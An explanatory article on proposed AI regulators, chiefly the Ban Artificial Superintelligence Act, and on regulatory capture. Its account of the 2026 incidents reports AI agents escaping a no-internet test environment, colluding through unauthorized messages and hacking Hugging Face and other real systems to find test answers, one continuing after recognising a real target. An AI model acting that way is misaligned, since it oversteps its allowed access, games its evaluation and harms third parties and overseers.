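# Government agencies to stop superintelligent AI, and the risk that AI companies capture them

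## What an AI regulator would do, and what regulatory capture means

An AI regulator is a public agency with legal power over the companies that build artificial intelligence. Many countries have similar agencies for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. The United States has no federal AI regulator, but lawmakers there and elsewhere have proposed several such agencies. The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill that would create a cabinet-level department able to forbid the most powerful systems. Critics on the left and right worry that the companies would end up steering the agency that oversees them, which economists call regulatory capture.

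### How an agency differs from a law that courts enforce

A government can control a dangerous activity without an agency. People who are harmed can sue, and judges decide their cases under general principles of law or a statute passed by the legislature. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article that prefers this approach for AI, describes how it worked for elevators. Around 1900, American courts held elevator builders to the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Builders had to use materials fit for the job, and could not prove they had taken reasonable care just by showing that other builders did the same. Legislatures soon added statutes on rope strength, brakes and the qualifications of operators. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The article treats these statutes as a warning because many quickly went out of date.

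An agency differs from both in that the legislature delegates some of its power to a permanent staff, who use it from day to day. They write the detailed rules and can rewrite them when the technology changes. They can require a license for an activity, which makes it illegal until they permit it. They also inspect companies and punish those that break the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration does all of this for medicines. A company must show the agency its trial results before it sells a new drug, and inspectors visit the factory afterwards.

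For AI, much of the argument is about timing. A court usually acts after someone has suffered harm and can point to whoever caused it. *Law Proofing the Future* concedes that identifying who caused the harm may be hard, for instance when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that was never there and nobody can trace the error to a particular design choice. It argues that courts can adapt. People who want an agency tend to have much larger harms in mind, too large for any lawsuit to repair, so they want officials to examine a system before it does any damage. The drawback is that officials must then judge a system that has not yet hurt anyone, and most of what they need to know is inside the company.

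### Superintelligence, frontier AI and compute thresholds

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Legal definitions differ from this and from each other. The press release for the American bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow human governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. A model might be able to subvert a shutdown command and still be worse than people at many other tasks, so a ban in those terms would cover more than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

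Frontier AI is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. The term is hard to use in law because the set of most capable models changes every few months, and a company needs to know in advance whether a rule will apply to it.

Many lawmakers have therefore turned to a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, has one at 10²⁶. A developer can work out the figure before training starts:

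operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

If a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Developers can't calculate what a model will be able to do the way they can calculate the number of operations needed to train it. They have to test the model once it exists. Regulators would count operations mainly for this reason, which is more practical than scientific. The count is only a rough measure of danger. Better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Somebody needs the power to change it, and companies with models near the threshold care a good deal about who has that power.

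### What capture is

*Law Proofing the Future* quotes a widely used definition of regulatory capture from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research. In the broad sense, capture is the process through which special interests affect any form of state intervention. In the narrow sense, it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Frontier AI developers compete with one another, so they are not strictly monopolies, but the narrow definition is easily extended to them.

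The idea is older than Dal Bó's review. Most accounts start with George Stigler, a Chicago economist who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it operates "primarily for" their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". In the model that grew out of his work, established companies want strict rules because those rules keep new competitors out. Later researchers also count cases where companies get a rule weakened or get officials to stop enforcing it. Both versions appear in arguments about AI, so people who warn of capture often differ on whether they fear strict rules that shut out competitors or rules that are weak or unenforced.

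*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with AI policy experts, defines regulatory capture as industry influence leading to a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. A bad rule that officials devise on their own is therefore a mistake rather than capture. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule hasn't captured them either, and agencies do need to hear from companies that understand the technology.

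Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply a stricter test, asking for evidence that the industry meant to push policy away from the public interest, acted on that intention, and plausibly caused part of the shift. They don't accept profit from a rule as sufficient evidence, since a company can profit by accident or from a rule that also serves everyone else. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and compare this to convicting a son of murder because neighbors heard him arguing with his father a few days before the father died. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, from weak, where regulation still does some net good, to strong, where the public would be better off without it.

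All of these definitions depend on what the public interest is, and people disagree about that for AI. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts also mentioned innovation, competitiveness, privacy and fairness. If an agency delayed a company's model for six months of safety tests and a large rival gained, someone who cares most about safety would think the agency was doing its job, while someone who cares most about competition might suspect capture.

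### The four channels

Research on capture describes four main channels through which companies gain influence over officials. The most familiar is money, mainly donations to politicians, who write the laws and set agency budgets. The prospect of future jobs is a less visible influence, because an official who hopes to join the industry later has a reason to go easy on it now (the movement of staff in both directions is called the "revolving door"). Companies also control information, since they know their products better than any inspector and can choose what to tell the agency. The last channel is a shared outlook. Officials who come from the same circles as a company's staff, or who admire them, may start to see problems as the staff do.

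*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, grants that capture need not be corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how it could happen even when officials mean well. Officials know they lack expertise, so they ask the people who have it. Those people work for the dominant companies and tend to recommend what their own company already does as best practice. A smaller competitor that builds its systems differently then struggles to comply.

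### Shaping the law and bending the agency

In public debate, "capture" can mean that companies shape the law that creates an agency, or that they influence an agency that already exists. The two can happen years apart. Dal Bó's wide definition covers both, while the narrow one covers only influence over an existing agency. Carpenter and Moss also cover both, by including the phrase "in law or application" in their definition.

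An interviewee at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to shape the European Union's AI Act. The efforts the interviewee described were to raise the compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen an exemption for open-source models. By contrast, when an agency starts to favor the companies it regulates, the law stays the same, but the agency issues permits faster, its inspectors stop asking awkward questions, and its fines are small.

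Industry influence over a law is weak evidence that the industry will capture the agency enforcing it, and vice versa. When a chief executive lobbies for a licensing bill, that is a reason to check the draft for clauses that suit the company, but it is little help in predicting whether the licensing office will do the company's bidding ten years later. An industry may also fight a law bitterly, lose, and then win over the agency that the law created. The remedies differ too, because lobbying rules apply while legislators are drafting, and rules on where officials may work next apply to an agency's staff.

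The distinction also determines what evidence is available. Researchers can study lobbying over AI laws directly because it is already happening. Predictions about how a federal AI department would behave after twenty years have to rely for now on evidence from railways, airlines, oil drilling and other industries with long-standing regulators.

A third possibility, easily missed when people talk about "capture", is that companies use their influence to prevent an agency from being created or to keep its powers trivial. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules strict enough to shut out competitors.

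### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps using computer tools. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff were testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no internet access. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet, exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and searched other companies' machines for solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

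The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face had already publicly reported an intrusion when an alert on July 19 set off the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

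Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, they did. One model kept attacking after identifying its target as a real company in its written reasoning. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before it was removed. The third stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

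Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in this case had given the model internet access on purpose. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

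All this happened in tests, and a regulator that reviewed only products on their way to market would have had no reason to look at OpenAI's research model. The incidents also show how much a regulator would depend on the companies for information. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of OpenAI's models, but most of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies whose models carried them out.

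Some company heads had already asked for rules. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for mandatory testing by third parties. He wanted officials to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that the tests showed were too dangerous, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In September, Amodei urged the leading companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said safety measures should be given time to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

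An executive might ask for regulation because they fear the technology, because they want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or both. By the standard that Carpenter and Moss set, the request alone does not prove either motive.

In June, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads them as a move away from the relatively free hand the administration had given AI companies. But as pressure for binding rules grew over the summer, Trump publicly opposed them. He saw AI as a contest with China that the United States was winning, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and Congress was too divided to act without him. On September 29, six days after the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act unveiled their bill,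 Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, report that he promised never to "stifle" the technology, announced a voluntary accord with the companies, and told reporters that the companies understood they had to "self-police".

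## The case for a federal department that bans superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the bill on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on a wider group of advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready to regulate them.

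### What the bill would forbid for good

The permanent ban applies to developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

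The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the bill, a system has to exceed human ability, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The earlier wording would have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning, which is OpenAI's stated goal. The bill allows AGI as long as it only equals people, but it is hard to see how it would stay at that level. Computers are already far ahead at arithmetic, chess and recall, so a system that caught up everywhere else would probably surpass people in most things soon afterwards.

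Officials would have trouble applying either definition. For the first, they would need to list the tasks and decide whether to compare the system with an ordinary adult or with the best specialist in each field. A model can beat the ordinary adult at most written tasks long before it beats the specialists. The second definition is even harder to apply because officials can't safely test directly whether a system could overthrow humanity. They would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities that they can test.

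The bill calls such abilities "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It defines them as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of the six, and it would count a company's internal use as deployment.

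The first item is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still, perhaps faster than officials can follow. The list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; deceiving people; and modifying its own functions.

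These abilities are precursors in different senses. A system that improves itself might become superintelligent, and one that deceives people might hide its capabilities from testers. A model that helps design a virus is dangerous even if it never gets any smarter, so a law on biological weapons could cover that ability just as well.

As Reason describes it, the precursor ban applies to systems of any size. A small model trained to break into computers would be illegal, however little computing it took to make. Because the ban covers possession and internal use, it could have applied to OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

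### The pause and the department's powers

The pause would start immediately. Stan reports that it would cover "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets one ten times as high, at 10²⁶, according to the bill-tracking website Congress Docket.

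The pause would end once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The department doesn't fully control either condition, because Congress would have to fund the staff and the Senate would have to confirm a secretary. A Congress hostile to AI could prolong the pause for years by withholding the money, while an administration that opposed the pause could hire quickly, publish minimal rules and declare the conditions met. Companies with idle chips would press for a quick end to the pause from the first day.

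Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI. The charter would cover the company as a whole, like a national bank's federal charter. For each model, the company would also have to get its plan cleared before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. The Food and Drug Administration similarly requires a drug company to get permission before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. A drug's danger to people starts with the first patient, but the sponsors think an AI model can be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory, so they want officials involved before training begins.

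The department would monitor the system for dangerous capabilities at every stage between the plan and the approval. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, and the bill has further protections against capture. With the board's advice, officials could avoid taking the companies' word on technical questions. Independent members might be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that develop them.

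Sanders and Casar also have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligent system. The department would need to destroy a system only if its earlier checks had failed. Destroying a model means deleting every copy of its parameters, the numbers that it learns in training. This is easy enough when the only copies are on one company's servers, but close to impossible once people have shared them on the internet. It also requires that the system can't stop anyone from deleting it, which is doubtful for a system able to disempower humanity.

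People who break the bans or get around the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means a government dissolves the company. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The last part of the bill would require the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. It would also make it American policy to use tools such as export controls to stop anyone from developing superintelligence in other countries.

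### How the bill would apply to one model

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model uses each parameter about once to make a prediction, which takes a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each one. For this model the total is

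6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The bill covers the model, which is 80% over the threshold. On 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take about 52 days.

The company could stay under the threshold by cutting the training data to 8 trillion tokens, so that the same model would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The company could also use a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token, because the rule of thumb then counts only the active ones. Either way, it would avoid the pause, and probably the charter, but the precursor ban would still apply.

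Say the company goes ahead with the full run, and the bill becomes law on day 20. The company would have to stop with about 32 days of training left. It would then have to wait for the department to hire staff and publish its rules. After that, the company would apply for a charter and submit a plan for the model, though it could only guess at what the model would be able to do.

Training resumes, and the department monitors it. When the model is finished, tests show that it can design AI experiments, write the code for them and run them without help. The department might well decide that this counts as automating AI research. If so, the company possesses a banned system. On a literal reading of the law, it may have been breaking the law since partway through training, before anybody had tested for the ability.

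The sponsors presumably don't want to jail people for that, since they gave the department the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. But removal would be hard here. The skills a model needs to automate AI research are mostly ordinary programming and mathematics, and a model without them would be much less useful to customers. If the company succeeded, it could ask for final approval and release the model, but otherwise it would have spent the money on a model that nobody is allowed to use, even inside the company.

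### Why the sponsors want a department

In an announcement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the heads of the major AI companies publicly acknowledge that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. He thinks it irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. His office cites the summer's break-ins and some of the messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective", and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also notes that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and warns that a bioweapon made this way might kill tens of millions. When the bill came out, Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call.

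The break-ins are good evidence that companies can lose track of their own systems during tests, but weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence, because the agents were looking for answers to a test and the damage was limited. The sponsors' case for a ban also depends on the premise that failures of this kind will do more harm as systems become more capable. That is plausible, and many people in the field believe it, but incidents from one summer aren't enough to establish it.

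The sponsors also argue against relying on company promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes three. OpenAI and Meta each promised in 2025 to stop developing their systems if these went beyond what the companies could operate safely. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying new models if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. The sponsors say that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

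All of these promises are conditional, and unless an outsider has a say, each company decides whether the condition has been met, despite having a large financial stake in the answer. A company could keep its promise and never stop, as long as it continued to find its own safeguards adequate. Casar complained to reporters about commitments that rest on a company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry." In the announcement, he called the most advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck".

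This is an argument for some outside judge, but a much smaller office than a cabinet department could do that job. The case for a full department is that the rest of the bill requires so much work. Somebody has to write the rules that end the pause, review the plans, watch the training runs and look for precursor abilities in unreleased models. If Congress banned superintelligence without creating an agency, enforcement would depend on a prosecutor hearing about a violation, most likely from a whistleblower or after an accident.

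Sanders also argues on democratic grounds that the public should decide the future of humanity, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." A department gives the public a say only if it stays independent of the companies whose decisions it takes over, so capture would weaken this argument more than the argument from danger. A captured department might still prevent some accidents, but the companies would be making the decisions again.

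Some employees of those companies have endorsed the bill, and Cappelletti quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

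These endorsements deserve some weight because the signers work close to the technology and are asking Congress to ban something their employers may be trying to build. However, the signers are a self-selected group, and their statements offer more conclusions than evidence. The endorsements also complicate the worry that officials hired from the industry will bring its outlook with them, because a department that hired from OpenAI would not necessarily get people who think as OpenAI's management does.

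### Whether the bill bans AI that already exists

Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw models that frontier developers have already built. The evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who warned in their September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Both abilities are on the precursor list.

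Schlangen also cites an estimate, published in November by the research group METR, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Schlangen acknowledges that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also uses the word "automate" without a qualifier.

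Casar has said, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but this doesn't answer the objection, which is about the most capable models. The sponsors and their critic seem to agree about the facts on those models, since the press release listed the same abilities as reasons for alarm. They disagree about whether such models should be legal.

If Schlangen is right about the wording, a model that can automate AI research would stay illegal even after the pause, which the sponsors describe as temporary. The bill would then permanently keep frontier AI below its 2026 level, even for companies with a charter and an approved plan, unless they found a way to remove the forbidden abilities. Much would depend on how the department interpreted "automate", and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for a lenient interpretation.

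Schlangen also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Another objection is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, which is accurate and is what the sponsors intend. Schlangen's third objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. A defender of the bill could answer that if only intentional violations were crimes, executives could reduce their legal risk by testing their models less. The objection is stronger because the bill's wording is vague, so an engineer might face prison for misjudging how much a model speeds up research.

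### Lost benefits, China and a more measured approach

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, objected on different grounds when Sanders and Casar first announced the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He expects more capable systems to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

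Casar is also excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and the bill would still let a company train a small model to read X-rays, for example. But Castro is talking about more capable systems, which the bill would stop. Neither side has estimated the loss. A pause of a year or two would delay whatever treatments advanced AI might have found in that time. A permanent freeze would be a far greater loss, so the strength of this objection depends a good deal on whether Schlangen has read the precursor list correctly.

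The objection about China rests on the fear that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will continue and take the lead. President Trump backs this objection. In the week the sponsors unveiled the bill, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

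Some company heads have said they could accept a slowdown on the same condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announcing an earlier bill in March, cites two of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

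In reply, the sponsors point to the duty to seek treaties. Sanders urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, who was visiting Washington that week. But the pause at home would begin at once, whatever China did, so the sponsors have to accept a period in which American companies have stopped and Chinese ones may not have. The danger depends on how long that period lasts and how big the American lead is. If the lead is as big as Trump says, the United States could risk a short pause. A long one would be much riskier, and nobody can say in advance how long it would take to staff the department and write its rules.

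This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Trump's view of AI as a race assumes that the country that builds superintelligence first will control it. Sanders expects that it "could act independently of human control", in which case no country would win the race. Someone who is unsure who is right might still want the treaty before the pause, because a country that has already stopped has less to offer in negotiations. But negotiations take years, and the companies would keep building more advanced systems in the meantime.

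The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the danger seriously, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for pushing Congress to act, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI.

When Sanders introduced the bill, he argued against half measures by comparing the situation to racing towards a cliff. A driver in that position does more than ease off the gas, he said: "You hit the brakes." The comparison will persuade people who already believe the danger from superintelligence is close. People who think the danger is distant, or may not exist, have more reason to ask what would be lost by stopping.

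### Where the bill stands

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Party lines are less fixed on AI than on most subjects. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose data centers. It takes the bill as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, even if this attempt fails.

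Casar has since started to talk about a narrower bill that would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X. According to Reason, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even get Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A skinny bill could not simply copy that act's language, because it would have to define recursive self-improvement, and the act does not.

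## Other proposed agencies: testing, licensing and international inspection

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would test models, license companies and enforce a ban. Other proposals would give an agency only one or two of these jobs, or have several countries share them. The proposals differ most in whether officials who found something alarming could stop the company or only write a report about it.

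### Testing at the Department of Energy

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The threshold would therefore be slow to update, but no company could get it raised by winning over a single official.

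The department would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list includes loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will break into a practice server, but not how it will affect wages.

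Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and parameters. Anyone who released a covered system without meeting these duties would pay at least $1 million a day. However, the system would not have to pass the tests. If the tests showed that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, the department would send the company a formal report, but the bill would not stop the company from releasing the model.

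Internal use doesn't count as deployment either, unlike in the Sanders and Casar bill. But a developer's duties start once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could have asked to see OpenAI's research model before the Hugging Face break-in if the model was above the threshold. It could not have ordered OpenAI to stop using the model.

The sponsors say the program is meant to give Congress test data on which to base later rules. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements or new agency it might need. The program would also develop options, up to nationalization, for use if superintelligence seems likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

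Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by a close reader of security bills, calls this a de facto regulatory scheme and expects it to become active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. The first claim is right to the extent that companies would face large fines for withholding information. The prediction is less certain, because the department couldn't refuse a release unless Congress passed another law, and the program would expire if Congress did nothing. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

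### Licensing proposals since 2023

A licensing agency could refuse permission after a bad test result. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed one to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. The agency would license any project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Altman suggested safety standards that would include audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers. He said the rules should not slow down small startups or open-source projects.

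Blumenthal chaired that subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. In September 2023 they published a framework for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Companies would have to register their models, test them before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies applying for licenses. The senators also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to reduce the risk of capture.

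Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a longer case that summer in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies spread quickly. They recommended setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and enforcing compliance, possibly through licensing.

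The United States has not adopted licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal never turned their full framework into law, and S. 2938, which they introduced two years later, would require testing but not a license. The reporting proposals made the most progress. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

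Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators. Koonin writes in a Hoover Institution paper that the order prohibits reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that it was scaled back from a draft that the president withdrew. A future administration that wanted licensing would therefore need at least a new order, and probably a law.

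ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, still promotes the idea. Its brief for American lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning the government's testing institute into an independent regulator. Commissioners from both parties would run it and serve staggered terms, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would need a license to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to show how it would manage the risks and shut the system down. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need another license and would have to declare the product's purpose.

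ControlAI would also license data centers able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. Their owners would have to track the hardware and know who their customers are. A data center just below that limit would take a long time to reach the training threshold:

10²⁵ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

Ten such data centers working together could do it in about four months, so the regulator would also have to watch for companies that split a training run among several sites. Even below the thresholds, the proposal would ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and the use of AI to improve other AI. A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models, which would give this regulator more power to impose bans than the ones Altman and the senators proposed.

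ControlAI sees a national regulator as only a first step. Its longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts with laws and institutions intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which each country could set up immediately. Countries would then create international institutions so that rivalry between states, or a secret project, would not undo the national rules. Finally, researchers would work on forms of powerful AI that people can control. The plan assumes that there is a risk of extinction, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that risk.

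### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has published a draft treaty with a much more detailed design for international inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objection about China that Sanders and Casar also face. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

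The treaty would therefore put both countries in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

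The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like the second definition in the Sanders and Casar bill. Instead of testing for that ability, the treaty would presume that anyone who trains AI in breach of its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. The limits are:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without approval.
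- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a country must report the run in advance and get approval.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would start. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would also ban further training above 10²³ operations on models that existed before it, because nobody could recall the copies already in circulation.

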